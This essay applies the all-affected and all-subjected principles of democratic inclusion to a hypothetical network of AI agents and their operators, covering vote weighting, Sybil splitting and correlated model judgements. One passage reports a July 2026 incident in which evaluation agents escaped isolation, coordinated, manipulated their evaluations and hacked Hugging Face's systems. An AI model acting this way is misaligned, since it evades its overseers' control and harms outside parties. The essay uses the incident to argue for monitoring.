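Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a version of this principle in 2007. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) contrasts it with the view that history or shared sentiment fixes a community's membership before democracy begins. He rejects that view because it implies that nobody could have objected on democratic grounds when women or the working classes had no vote. It also implies that a community in which one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one in which every adult could.

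Another common example is a state that builds a nuclear power station beside its border. People across the border bear much of the risk but have no say in the decision.

Miller agrees that such exclusions can be wrong but asks why being affected should give anyone a right to take part. A vote may help people protect their interests, but only if it changes the result. A small minority may lose every time, and the majority may even harden its position when newcomers challenge it. Another argument is that a group may impose a decision on people only after a procedure in which they could put their case. Miller replies that people can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. A selection committee should judge every job candidate fairly, but it doesn't have to let the candidates join. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, cites the philosopher Robert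 Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may be deeply affected by a woman's choice of husband but have no right to vote on it.

If Miller is right, some affected parties are entitled to be consulted but not to have standing, a recognised right to take part in changing a rule. But job candidates face a single decision and then go elsewhere, while Ostrom's irrigators live under the rotation every week and cannot easily leave.

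### The all-subjected principle

The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people bound by a decision should have a say in it. This principle would give no say to the neighbours of a nuclear power station, because the decision to build it affects them but doesn't require them to do anything.

"Bind" can mean that a rule is addressed to a person and he therefore has a duty to obey it, or that others can force him to obey. Both are usually true of an ordinary law. Miller thinks being bound supports a claim to take part better than merely being affected does. Enforceable rules open some options to a person and close others, and whoever makes them may come to dominate him. A voice and a vote give him some, but never complete, protection against that.

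Valentini finds exceptions here too. A teacher sets rules for her pupils, and the pupils' lack of a vote doesn't make those rules invalid. A householder may call the police to keep out an intruder who never agreed to the rule against trespass. She also doubts that voting preserves the freedom of people who are outvoted, since they must obey a rule they opposed. She grants that taking part can express equal status and give people a sense that the rule is partly theirs. The experiments at Brown give some support to that last claim, at least in small groups.

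The principle can also leave out people who seem to deserve a say. Miller imagines a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. The association binds nobody, but a resident should surely be able to join the discussion. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle works best as part of the wider all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case.

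### How far "affected" reaches

Critics of the all-affected principle object that almost any decision affects almost anyone in some way. Goodin accepts much of this. On the narrowest reading, only people affected by the actual decision get a vote. This is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes. Suppose the six operators vote to let agents read home addresses. The people whose addresses are on record are then affected and should have had a vote. But if they had voted, the proposal would have failed and they would not have been affected.

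To avoid incoherence, Goodin counts everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". This leads him to an ideal in which everyone in the world may vote on everything. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which is what philosophers wanted it for.

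Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm, because those whom a proposal doesn't affect will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. That may hold in a large electorate, but it fails in the hypothetical network. Suppose the operators favour a new division of the quota by four votes to two, and each of the 5,000 people on record votes by tossing a coin. The random votes would typically give one side a lead of several dozen, far more than the operators' lead of two. The division that most operators favour would then win about 51 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if no operator had voted. Goodin himself notes that his argument fails if the extra votes are not random, and operators with money at stake would have good reason to campaign for those votes.

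The all-subjected principle is also broad. Goodin's chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) cites laws that a state applies to foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting the state's currency or planning acts of terrorism. Under the principle, those foreigners should have a vote on these laws. Miller answers that a law doesn't shape the life of someone who will almost certainly never encounter it, and that states should make fewer laws of that kind.

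Some versions are more moderate. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This avoids the circle, because a state's powers are known before anyone votes. In a 2024 chapter, Goodin suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide up authority. Valentini gives up on a general test and thinks that who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice, the values at stake and what is feasible.

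### Resource users, and the women left out

Ostrom could largely avoid this dispute because of the cases she chose. In a 2024 chapter, Goodin imagines a closed country, much like Japan just before American warships arrived in the 1850s, where nothing the government does affects anyone outside. In such a country, the people who live near one another are also the people affected by the laws and the people bound by them. Ostrom's cases came close to this, and the communities she studied mostly gave standing to the resource's users.

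But the users entitled to take part in changing the rules were often only some of the people who depended on the resource. In the Japanese villages, for example, only the head of each household sat in the assembly, so the other members lived under the same rules but had at most an indirect say in them.

The economist Bina Agarwal (2001) examined this kind of exclusion in community forestry groups in India and Nepal, in which villagers manage forests owned by the state or the community. In *Participatory exclusions, community forestry, and gender*, she drew on extensive fieldwork and existing case studies, and found that groups that looked participatory could shut out large parts of the village, especially women. This exclusion matters because women gather the firewood in much of rural South Asia, and they may have to walk further for fuel if a group closes a forest to let it recover.

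Agarwal traces the exclusion to rules, norms and perceptions. A rule can exclude women by giving each household one membership, which the husband then takes. Women may attend every meeting and say nothing if a norm discourages them from speaking in front of older men. Men who think women know little about forests may ignore a woman who does speak. CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, summarises her explanation as interlocking inequalities in the household, the community and the state.

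She also distinguishes six forms of participation, of which the first three are nominal, passive and consultative. A woman whose name is on the membership list participates nominally, and one whose opinion the committee asks for participates consultatively, but neither can necessarily change a rule. A researcher who counted members would find that the group met Ostrom's third principle, but might find otherwise after asking who could modify the rules.

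CIFOR reports that Agarwal tested her ideas further in a later book, *Gender and Green Governance*, and found that groups with more women on their decision-making bodies did significantly better at both conserving the forest and meeting local needs. Like other comparisons between villages, this one can't rule out that better-run groups were also more willing to admit women. *Unpacking 'gender' in joint forest management*, an interview study in two Indian states, describes many obstacles that kept women from taking an active part even where the rules provided for their participation. It also warns against treating women as a single group, because their interests and power differ.

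### One rule change, several lists of voters

The hypothetical network illustrates how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose an operator currently has to delete its copy of a person's record as soon as the agent finishes its task, and a proposed rule would let operators keep copies for 90 days. If a third of the 150,000 requests an hour fetch records that the operator has fetched before, the change would cut demand to 100,000, the most the service can answer. The shortage would end, and all six operators would gain.

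The people described in the records would bear the risk. The operators could hold up to 30,000 copies of the 5,000 records between them, and a thief could steal them from six more places. Suppose too that the network has authority to set quotas, make rules about the existing records and decide which AI models the agents may run on. The table shows who would have standing under different tests.

| Party | Uses the service | Bound by the 90-day rule | Affected by the 90-day rule | Affected by some rule the network has authority to make | Affected by any possible rule |
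|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principals | Through an operator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model developers | No | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 people on record | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General public | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The principals here are customers, such as the traveller whose agent books a trip. They would get faster service, but the rule doesn't require them to do anything. A customer who is also on record has a second, more serious interest. The model developers, the companies that make the AI models the agents run on, have little reason to care how long an operator keeps a record. But the network could end a developer's business there by banning its model. Under Hultin Rosenberg's version, the developers and the people on record would therefore have standing, even in a vote on quotas that doesn't concern them.

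If only users vote, or only those whom the rule binds, the 90-day rule passes by six votes to none, and the people who bear most of the risk have no vote. The all-subjected principle gives a poor answer here even by its supporters' own reasoning. They want to protect people from domination, and the people on record are exposed to the operators' power even though the rule doesn't require them to do anything.

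Valentini's discussion of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union suggests another reason to include them. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum. This troubled her more than her exclusion from that year's American presidential election, although she thought the American result probably mattered more to her. One reason she gives is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote. Another is that she had moved there on terms that British voters could now change without her, though she admits it is debatable whether those terms had ever ruled out such a change. The people on record may be in the same position. If they gave their details when operators had to delete every copy immediately, the 90-day rule would change the arrangement after they had entered it.

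The network could also protect the people on record without giving them a vote. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would let any group regulate its own affairs as long as it doesn't injure outsiders, and would rather limit what the group may do than enlarge its membership. The network could follow him by forbidding operators to keep any copy unless the person on record agrees. That would work well for retention, where each person can decide about her own record, but less well for rules the network must set once for everybody, such as how the service checks an agent's identity before releasing a record. Goodin's suggestion of a vote limited to the relevant subject fits those rules better. The people on record would vote on record rules and leave quotas to the operators. With one vote each, they would outnumber the operators by more than 800 to one, so the network would also have to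 decide how much each vote should count.

### Whether agents have interests of their own

The table does not include the 1,000 agents. Read literally, the all-subjected principle might cover them more clearly than anyone else, because the service refuses an agent's request once the quota runs out. But being restricted in this way is not enough to justify giving an agent a vote, since a lock also restricts what a delivery robot can do.

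Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) explain in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* that both principles describe a relation between a decision and someone it affects or binds, but neither specifies what sort of being can stand in that relation. Two further tests are needed: one for what they call political patiency (the properties that make something's interests count politically) and one for political agency (the capacity for intentional political action or judgement).

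The case for including AI starts from the claim that being entitled to a say doesn't depend on being human. Associations already admit members that aren't human, such as companies and municipalities, and all six operators in the hypothetical network may be companies. If certain properties entitle a person to a say, anything else with those properties has the same claim. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore assume that a future AI which resembled humans in every democratically relevant respect should be included, even though engineers had built it. They quote the philosopher Christian List, who argues that a sufficiently autonomous system is a new locus of agency, distinct from its designers, owners and operators.

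It is a separate question whether any present AI system qualifies. On a broad definition, an AI system has an interest in reaching the goals it works towards, but this definition includes far too much, because viruses are organised around goals in the same sense. Philosophers who want to avoid that result usually require sentience, meaning a capacity to feel, and sometimes a sense of self. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) used a chess-playing program as an example of existing AI. Today's agents can do vastly more, which strengthens the case that they have some kind of agency but doesn't show that they feel anything. The argument for giving agents standing in their own right therefore depends mainly on a condition that nobody has established they meet.

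Saunders would also require voters to be capable of action, because in his view democracy is about people acting together. Some beings with interests, such as babies, lack that capacity and so cannot vote. An AI agent may present the reverse difficulty, since it can act on a task without having any interests that count.

The agents' autonomy matters for describing a network as well as for deciding who deserves a vote. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with little autonomy, such as trading programs that carry out fixed strategies for financial firms, form a society of their operators and not of the agents. When agents are more autonomous, it may not be possible to trace a pattern of behaviour to any operator's choice. The operators' intentions then no longer explain everything that happens, but it doesn't follow that the agents are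 entitled to vote.

### Copies and replacements

Even if some AI systems had interests that counted, a single agent would be a poor unit of membership, because an operator can start more agents whenever it likes. In the hypothetical network, operator A already runs 600 of the 1,000 agents, so it would win every vote alone if each agent had one vote. Operator F runs 20, but by starting 961 more it could outvote the other five operators together, 981 to 980. A fee for registering each agent would slow F down, but it would also let operators buy votes.

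The copies would also add very little to the discussion. Six hundred agents running on the same model with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 600. A can also rewrite their instructions the night before the vote.

Rules are harder to enforce against agents that can be replaced. A penalty deters a farmer partly because he will be back at the canal next week, with the same neighbours and the same reputation. But an operator can delete a suspended agent and start an identical one under a new name, so a penalty that falls only on the agent has almost no effect. The network has to fine or suspend the operator instead.

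Anyone who defends agents' interests must also decide how to count them. If an operator makes a thousand copies of an agent that has a claim to be heard, there may be a thousand claims or only one. If there are a thousand, operators can create as many political claims as they like. It would be safer for the network to give such interests a fixed amount of representation, however many copies exist. Goodin describes a precedent, the guardians that societies appoint for people who cannot act for themselves, such as young heirs.

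### Human authority that answers to those affected

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that people should keep authority over what a population of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, and that they must be accountable to those affected for how they use it. Agents may then decide how to pursue the goals without a person approving every step. Because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure their agents, he places responsibility on identifiable people and organisations, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it used.

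These ideas are part of seven design principles that draw on Ostrom's work and on research into how scientists produce reliable knowledge. Törnberg illustrates them with scientific publishing in which agents write and review the papers.

| Principle | What it could mean for a journal run by agents |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Operators earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own |
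| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors keep their authority only if they perform well, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Functional differentiation | One judgement concerns whether a finding is sound, and a separate one how much attention it deserves |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Reviewers come from different operators and record their views before seeing anyone else's |
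| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and the journal rewards replications and challenges |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Researchers compare different rules by experiment, and people oversee their revision |

In Ostrom's terms, the sixth principle reserves decisions about constitutional and collective-choice rules for people and leaves agents some freedom at the operational level. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) take a similar position in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*. They want people to define and record every agent's objectives and to lead the audits. They worry that organisations will respond to fast-moving agents by adding automated supervisors, until people have little left to decide.

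Törnberg presents his principles as hypotheses and says nobody can assume that lessons from human institutions will carry over to agents. His test case is MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that he designed and operates. It implements five of the seven principles and holds lasting operators responsible for what their agents submit. An experiment there could show whether agents keep to the goals people set but, as he acknowledges, not whether those goals are legitimate. He also leaves open who "those affected" are, so a network that adopted his principles would still have to decide whether to count the people on record among them.

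An incident in July 2026 gives his argument some urgency. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations and intended to isolate them from one another. As Törnberg recounts it, the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and developed shared conventions. They went beyond their tasks by organising attempts to manipulate the evaluations, and about 700 took part in hacking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

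The incident shows that agents can develop working rules that no person wrote or approved. Denying them a vote does not prevent this, and a written rule that agents must stay apart achieves little if nobody checks. The incident is therefore good evidence for monitoring agents, but much weaker evidence about whether they should have standing, because agents can coordinate towards an unwanted objective without having interests that deserve a vote. Nothing in the incident suggests that a vote would have restrained them. All the agents were also part of one company's evaluations, so we can infer little from it about agents that work for rival operators.

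### Agents as proposers and proxies

Agents could take part in rule-making without becoming members. An agent could be a proposer, drafting a rule that people then decide whether to adopt. It could also be a proxy, voting on behalf of someone who has standing and who can instruct or replace it. In both roles, the operator or principal remains responsible for the result.

The best reason for letting agents propose rule changes is Ostrom's argument from local knowledge. An agent may have a record of every request the service refused. It could notice that most refusals come in the first minutes of each hour and suggest spreading the quota more evenly. The operators would lose useful information by ignoring such proposals, and they can use it without giving the agent a vote.

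But control over proposals is a kind of power. Goodin asks who sets the agenda as well as who votes on it. If agents draft every proposal and busy people approve whatever they receive, those people have only formal authority, like the women whose names were on the forest group's list. The operators would need enough time and information to reject a proposal, and the right to put forward their own.

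Proxies might help the 5,000 people on record most, since few of them would want to study changes to a data service. Goodin says a good guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them when they conflict with the guardian's own. An agent might learn what a person wants to keep private. Guaranteeing that it would act on those interests is harder if an operator supplies the agent, because the same operator may want to keep copies for 90 days and can change the agent's instructions.

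## Allocating seats and votes

Once a network has decided who has standing, it has to form those parties into a body that can make decisions. Everyone with standing could vote on each rule, or elect delegates to do so. The network could also reserve seats for each type of party, choose members by lot, or allocate votes in proportion to use, stake or payment. Real bodies often combine these methods.

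### Direct votes and elected delegates

In a direct vote, members decide on the rule itself, so nobody holds a seat. Members keep control of every decision, but they also have to study every proposal, so the method favours people with the time or the motive to take part. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage software and money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, use direct votes. Their members vote with tokens that anybody can buy. For example, token holders in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, vote for or against proposed changes. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that only about 5 per cent of the tokens in circulation are used in a typical DAO vote. At that turnout, someone who bought another 6 per cent could outvote everybody who normally takes part.

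Members can avoid most of this work by electing representatives, who then vote on the rules. Organised groups do well in elections because they can find candidates and get their supporters to vote. The method of election can also give a majority more than its share of seats. Suppose the six operators in the hypothetical network elect a three-member committee one seat at a time, and each operator has one vote per seat. If C, D, E and F vote together, they win all three seats.

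Only landowners may vote for the board of the Salt River Project, a public utility that serves more than 2 million people around Phoenix, Arizona. The Arizona Capitol Times' *Clean energy majority takes over SRP board, Turning Point falls short* (2026) puts the number of eligible customers at about 40,000. Acreage determines how many votes each landowner has, except for the at-large seats, where each has one. In April 2026, supporters of renewable energy won an 8-to-6 majority on the board. The student newspaper Mesa Legend, in *SRP election saw high turnout, Turning Point loses majority*, reported 36,000 votes, more than four times as many as in 2024.

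Most of the utility's customers could not vote. Those who did vote elected a new majority to the board, but the losing side kept the offices of president and vice president, which control what the board votes on, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Renewable energy advocates make gains* (2026). One member of the new majority said it would have to negotiate.

Elections have also helped AI agents in a simulation. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had language-model agents harvest a shared resource that regrew after each round. In some groups, candidates each proposed a harvesting policy every round, and the other agents elected a leader from among them by simple plurality. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55.4 per cent and their survival time by 128.6 per cent. But the voters were not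 acting for outside parties with conflicting interests, so the result may not carry over to agents that represent rival operators.

### Votes in proportion to stake, use or payment

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District in California supplied water to 193,000 acres of farmland. Only landowners could elect its directors, and each had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. One company, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, while most of the district's 77 residents had none. Some people with limited or no voting power sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973).

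The majority reasoned that landowners paid for the district in proportion to their votes. For one project, Boswell owed $817,685, while three smallholders with one vote each owed a total of $46. Landowners might never have accepted such charges on their land without a dominant say in how the district spent the money. The majority accepted that the district's decisions might affect residents too, but replied that those decisions also affect shoppers in distant cities who buy the crops. Goodin's critics raise the same worry about how many people count as "affected".

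In his dissent, Justice William Douglas described the flood of 1969. In an earlier flood, storing river water in the nearby Buena Vista Lake basin had protected the district. This time the board voted 6 to 4 to set aside a motion to divert water there. Douglas said this was because Boswell leased farmland in that basin and would have lost a season's crops. Some 88,000 acres of the district flooded. One resident, who had no vote because he owned no farmland, lived in a house 15½ feet below the crest of the flood.

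Allocating votes in proportion to payment favours the largest payer, and is fair only if the bill covers all the important burdens. In the hypothetical network, if operators pay for each request and operator A sends 60 per cent of them, it pays 60 per cent of the bill and gets 60 per cent of the votes. The 5,000 people on record pay nothing, so they have no votes, even though they would suffer most if a thief stole the records. Allocating votes in proportion to use also lets an operator gain influence by sending requests it doesn't need, although charging for each request makes this expensive.

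### Reserved seats for each type of party

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, gives each type of member a fixed share of votes. According to FSC's *Governance*, its members join an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Half of each chamber's votes belong to members from the Global North and half to members from the Global South. Within each of these six groups, organisations hold 90 per cent of the votes and individuals 10 per cent. The members elect a board, which governs between their assemblies.

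Each of the six groups has a sixth of the total vote, however many members it has. If one group has 50 organisations and another has 200, an organisation in the first has four times the voting weight of one in the second. Fixed shares protect small or poorly funded groups from larger ones. They also limit what anyone can gain by collecting proxies, the authority to vote for absent members. Under FSC (2019), one member may represent at most five organisations but any number of individuals. Even someone who held every individual's proxy would control only a tenth of the vote.

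Somebody has to choose the categories, though, and decide who belongs in each. Firms have reason to join whichever chamber gives them the most weight, or to fund friendly groups there. Reserved shares can also make it easy to block change when the chambers must agree, because any group whose consent is required can withhold it. Earthsight, which campaigns against the illegal timber trade, accuses the timber industry of organising to veto the most important reforms at the FSC's 2022 assembly in Bali (*Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*), though this is one side's account.

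### Selection by lot

A lottery needs only a list of eligible people and a random draw. It can give seats to people who would never stand for election, and nobody can win a seat by campaigning. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members chosen at random to reflect the adult population, with a judge as chair. It could only make recommendations. It recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum. A body chosen by lottery has only the powers that other rules give it.

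A random draw can also leave out a minority, especially when there are few seats. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 people on record have a particular reason to keep their home addresses secret. If the network draws six people, the probability that none of them belongs to this group is about 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If it draws 50, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. People who decline to serve can also skew the result, unless the organisers replace them with similar people.

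The allocation of seats also depends on which list the organisers draw from. If they drew names from the network's 1,000 agents, A would hold 60 per cent of the seats on average, compared with a sixth if they drew from the six operators with equal chances.

### Three ways to count the operators

The choice of what to count makes a similar difference in a vote. Under square-root weighting, a compromise between counting agents and counting operators, an operator with 100 agents has ten votes and one with 400 has twenty. The six operators' votes come to

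√600 + √200 + √100 + √50 + √30 + √20 ≈ 24.5 + 14.1 + 10 + 7.1 + 5.5 + 4.5 ≈ 65.7,

and A's share is 24.5/65.7, or about 37 per cent.

| Operator | Agents | One vote per agent | One vote per operator | Square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60% | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| B | 200 | 20% | 16.7% | 21.5% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| D | 50 | 5% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| E | 30 | 3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
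| F | 20 | 2% | 16.7% | 6.8% |

With one vote per agent, only a higher threshold, such as two thirds (667 votes), would stop A from passing rules alone. A would still have a veto, because the others have only 400 votes between them, and it could pass any rule with the support of either B or C.

Giving each operator one vote creates the opposite problem. C, D, E and F run only 200 of the 1,000 agents, but they can outvote A and B, for instance to divide the quota equally among operators.

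Square-root weights avoid both results. A cannot win alone, and C, D, E and F together have only 41 per cent. A and C could form a majority, as could B, C, D and E. If the aim is to give large operators more influence than small ones without letting them decide everything, square-root weighting looks like the best of the three methods, provided that the operators really are separate.

### Splitting and false identities

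Suppose A sets up six companies, each with 100 of its agents. Under square-root weighting each company has √100 = 10 votes, so A has 60 in place of its former 24.5. The other five operators still have 41.2, and A's share becomes

60 / (60 + 41.2) ≈ 59 per cent.

A has added no agents, and three companies would be enough to give it a majority, with 50.8 per cent of the votes. In general, an operator that divides w agents equally among n companies raises its votes from √w to n√(w/n) = √(nw). If every operator put each of its agents in a separate company, the network would return to one vote per agent and A would again have 60 per cent.

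Computer scientists call such a manoeuvre a Sybil attack. Bennett and colleagues show that it defeats any rule that allocates votes solely by how much an account holds. Suppose an account holding *m* tokens gets *f(m)* votes, where *f(m)* is more than zero. An attacker with *a* tokens can split them among about *a/m* accounts and cast about (*a/m*) × *f(m)* votes. The attacker's votes therefore grow at least in proportion to their tokens, however steeply the rule discounts large accounts.

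Fees for opening accounts do not solve the problem. Under square-root weighting, if each account costs c to open and use, an attacker with a tokens can get at most about a/(2√c) votes, ignoring any fixed setup cost. Someone with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes, and making accounts four times as expensive only halves the total. Bennett and colleagues applied their formulas to 50 past proposals in five DAOs. At Uniswap, matching all the votes cast on a typical proposal would cost about $303 million with one vote per token, but about $75,000 with square-root weights and many accounts. They assume that honest voters keep their tokens in one account and don't turn out in larger numbers to resist, so a real attack might cost more, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 4,000.

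Other methods of allocation have the same weakness. With one vote per operator, A's six companies would outvote the other five operators. Splitting can also distort a lottery. *On asymptotic fairness in voting with greedy sampling* (2021) analyses a draw that gives larger participants a better chance and continues until two different names appear. If the network filled two seats this way, A as a single operator could hold only one of them and would average 44 per cent of the seats. Split into six companies, it could hold both and would average 61 per cent.

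The Supreme Court saw a similar danger in the Tulare case. The majority wrote that if short-term tenants could vote, large landowners might give leases to loyal employees. To approve a project, the district required a majority of voters as well as a majority of votes, which protected small landowners. A network could likewise require support from most operators and from operators that together have most of the agents. But A's six companies would meet both requirements by themselves, since they are six of the 11 operators and have 600 of the 1,000 agents.

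Strict proportionality resists splitting. *On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (2020) proves for one class of voting schemes that members gain nothing by splitting or merging only if their weight is directly proportional to their holdings. One vote per agent passes this test, but an operator can gain votes by starting more agents. Votes in proportion to payment resist both splitting and adding agents, but they give control to whoever pays most. A network that can't tell its operators apart has no other safe choice, so it needs to verify identities before it can use any weighting that favours smaller operators.

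The network has to find out who controls each company and count companies under common control as a single operator, because all six of A's companies could be properly registered and would pass a check that they exist. For individuals, some DAOs use proof of personhood, a credential that each person is supposed to get only once. Bennett and colleagues warn that these systems may invade privacy or exclude people who can't enrol, and that attackers can buy other people's credentials. Proof of personhood protects a vote only if buying enough credentials costs more than winning is worth.

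Some false voters may get through anyway. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues on how large a majority a group needs to stop false voters from changing a rule against the genuine voters' wishes. They found that genuine voters could still make changes if at most a third of the electorate was false.

### Why a thousand copies add little judgement

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and all judge independently. Even a network that had verified every operator might want to poll all 1,000 agents for this reason. But agents that run on the same model do not judge independently, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

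Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if one voter's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make the same ones. If each voter's error has variance σ², the average error of n voters has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average error of m independent voters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters who would carry as much information:

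m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.5, m = 1,000/500.5, or about two. Adding voters barely helps, since m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here. A million such agents would carry no more information than two independent voters. If the network polled just one agent from each of its six operators, m would still be 6/3.5, or about 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this effect with nine language models from seven model families, usually one family per developer. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8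 per cent. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

Mixing models from different developers helped very little. The correlation between two models was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and a panel with the best model from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers and had to treat the people as interchangeable.

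Other tests give similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which suggests a larger benefit from variety than Kohli found. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 models that graded written answers had a correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable assumption for agents on similar models, though exact copies with the same instructions could come close to 1. All these tests used narrow judging tasks, and newer models may be less alike.

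The formula applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the service would crash at 120,000 requests an hour. It does not determine whose interests deserve votes. Most of the people on record may oppose the 90-day rule for the same reason, that a thief could steal their data. Their agreement adds little evidence about the risk of theft, but each of them would suffer a separate loss and has a separate claim to protection. A's 600 agents also add little independent judgement, but unlike these people they serve a single interest, A's, which A can defend with its own vote.

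### Seats for people who run no agents

The people on record do not need an agent or an account with an operator to hold seats. The network could set up a 12-member council for rules about records, with one seat for each of the six operators and six for the people on record. Each of those six members would represent about 833 people. The 5,000 people on record could not outvote the operators, as they could with one vote each, and the operators could not pass the 90-day rule by themselves.

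If the people on record had only three seats on a nine-member council, the operators could outvote them six to three every time, and having a vote would give them little more influence than being consulted. Frey, Keegan and Krafft make a related criticism of online platforms in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019), arguing that designers who value participation only because it makes users more compliant can get the same benefit from suggestion boxes and non-binding polls, which leave the owner in control.

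Giving each group an equal share of seats might not protect the people on record either. If operators, their customers and the people on record each had four seats, operators and customers could pass the 90-day rule by eight votes to four, because both would gain from the faster service. The council could prevent this by requiring a majority within each group for rules about records.

The network could elect the six members or draw them by lot. If only 5 per cent of the 5,000 voted, as in a typical DAO, 126 votes would win a two-way contest, and an operator could probably find that many friendly customers. A lottery would be harder to influence, but it could miss a minority. To reduce that risk, the network could draw a panel of 50 people and let the panel choose the six from among themselves, leaving out anyone who works for an operator.

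The service already holds a record on each person, so its invitation list can have one entry per record. Someone independent of the operators would have to remove duplicates and check that the people exist. Otherwise an operator with permission to add records could also add voters.

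## Keeping representatives answerable

Reserving seats for the people on record does not ensure that their representatives will act for them. On the 12-member council, each of their six representatives would represent about 833 people, most of whom would never read a proposed rule. An operator could offer one of the six a well-paid advisory post, and few of the 833 would hear about it. Communities can keep a representative answerable in several ways, but most fail if nobody finds out what the representative has done.

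### Instructions, reports, elections and exit

Constituents can bind a representative in advance by giving her instructions. The people on record might tell their six members to oppose any rule that lets operators keep copies for longer. If the council publishes its votes, anyone can check whether the members obeyed. But under those instructions, the members could not accept a compromise, such as seven days' storage in return for stronger security, without going back to 5,000 people for approval.

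Constituents learn from reports how a representative has used whatever freedom she has. If she writes the reports herself, she can leave out anything that embarrasses her, so a record of votes and meetings that she cannot edit is more useful.

Elections let voters choose somebody they trust, and the person they choose may behave well in order to win again. Recall, a vote to dismiss a representative before her term ends, spares constituents the wait for the next election, but her opponents can also use it to put pressure on her. If a tenth of her constituents could force a recall vote, an operator would need only 84 friendly customers to threaten a member who had voted against it.

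Term limits stop a long-serving member from building up favours and control of the agenda. But a representative in her last permitted term no longer needs anyone's vote. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2011) used audits of Brazilian local governments to compare mayors who could stand again with mayors who could not. Mayors eligible for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent fewer resources. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a body with term limits should also audit members in their final term.

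A dissatisfied constituent can also switch to another representative without anyone's agreement, whereas winning an election or a recall requires persuading a majority. The option to leave restrains representatives only if they have something to lose when a constituent goes.

### Elite capture in villages

Elite capture occurs when the richer or better-connected members of a participatory body control it for their own benefit. They can do this without breaking any rules, since they may have more time for meetings or employ the neighbours who would otherwise object. Ostrom found that canals were in worse repair where farmers thought an elite had made the rules. This is consistent with elite capture, although farmers may also be quicker to blame an elite when their canal is broken.

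Experiments give firmer evidence. In *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (2017), Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied 250 Afghan villages that were choosing local development projects. The villages were randomly assigned to choose by secret ballot or at consultation meetings. A secret ballot makes it harder for a landlord to know which tenants opposed him. Elites had more influence over the choice in the meetings, and villagers were more satisfied with the ballots.

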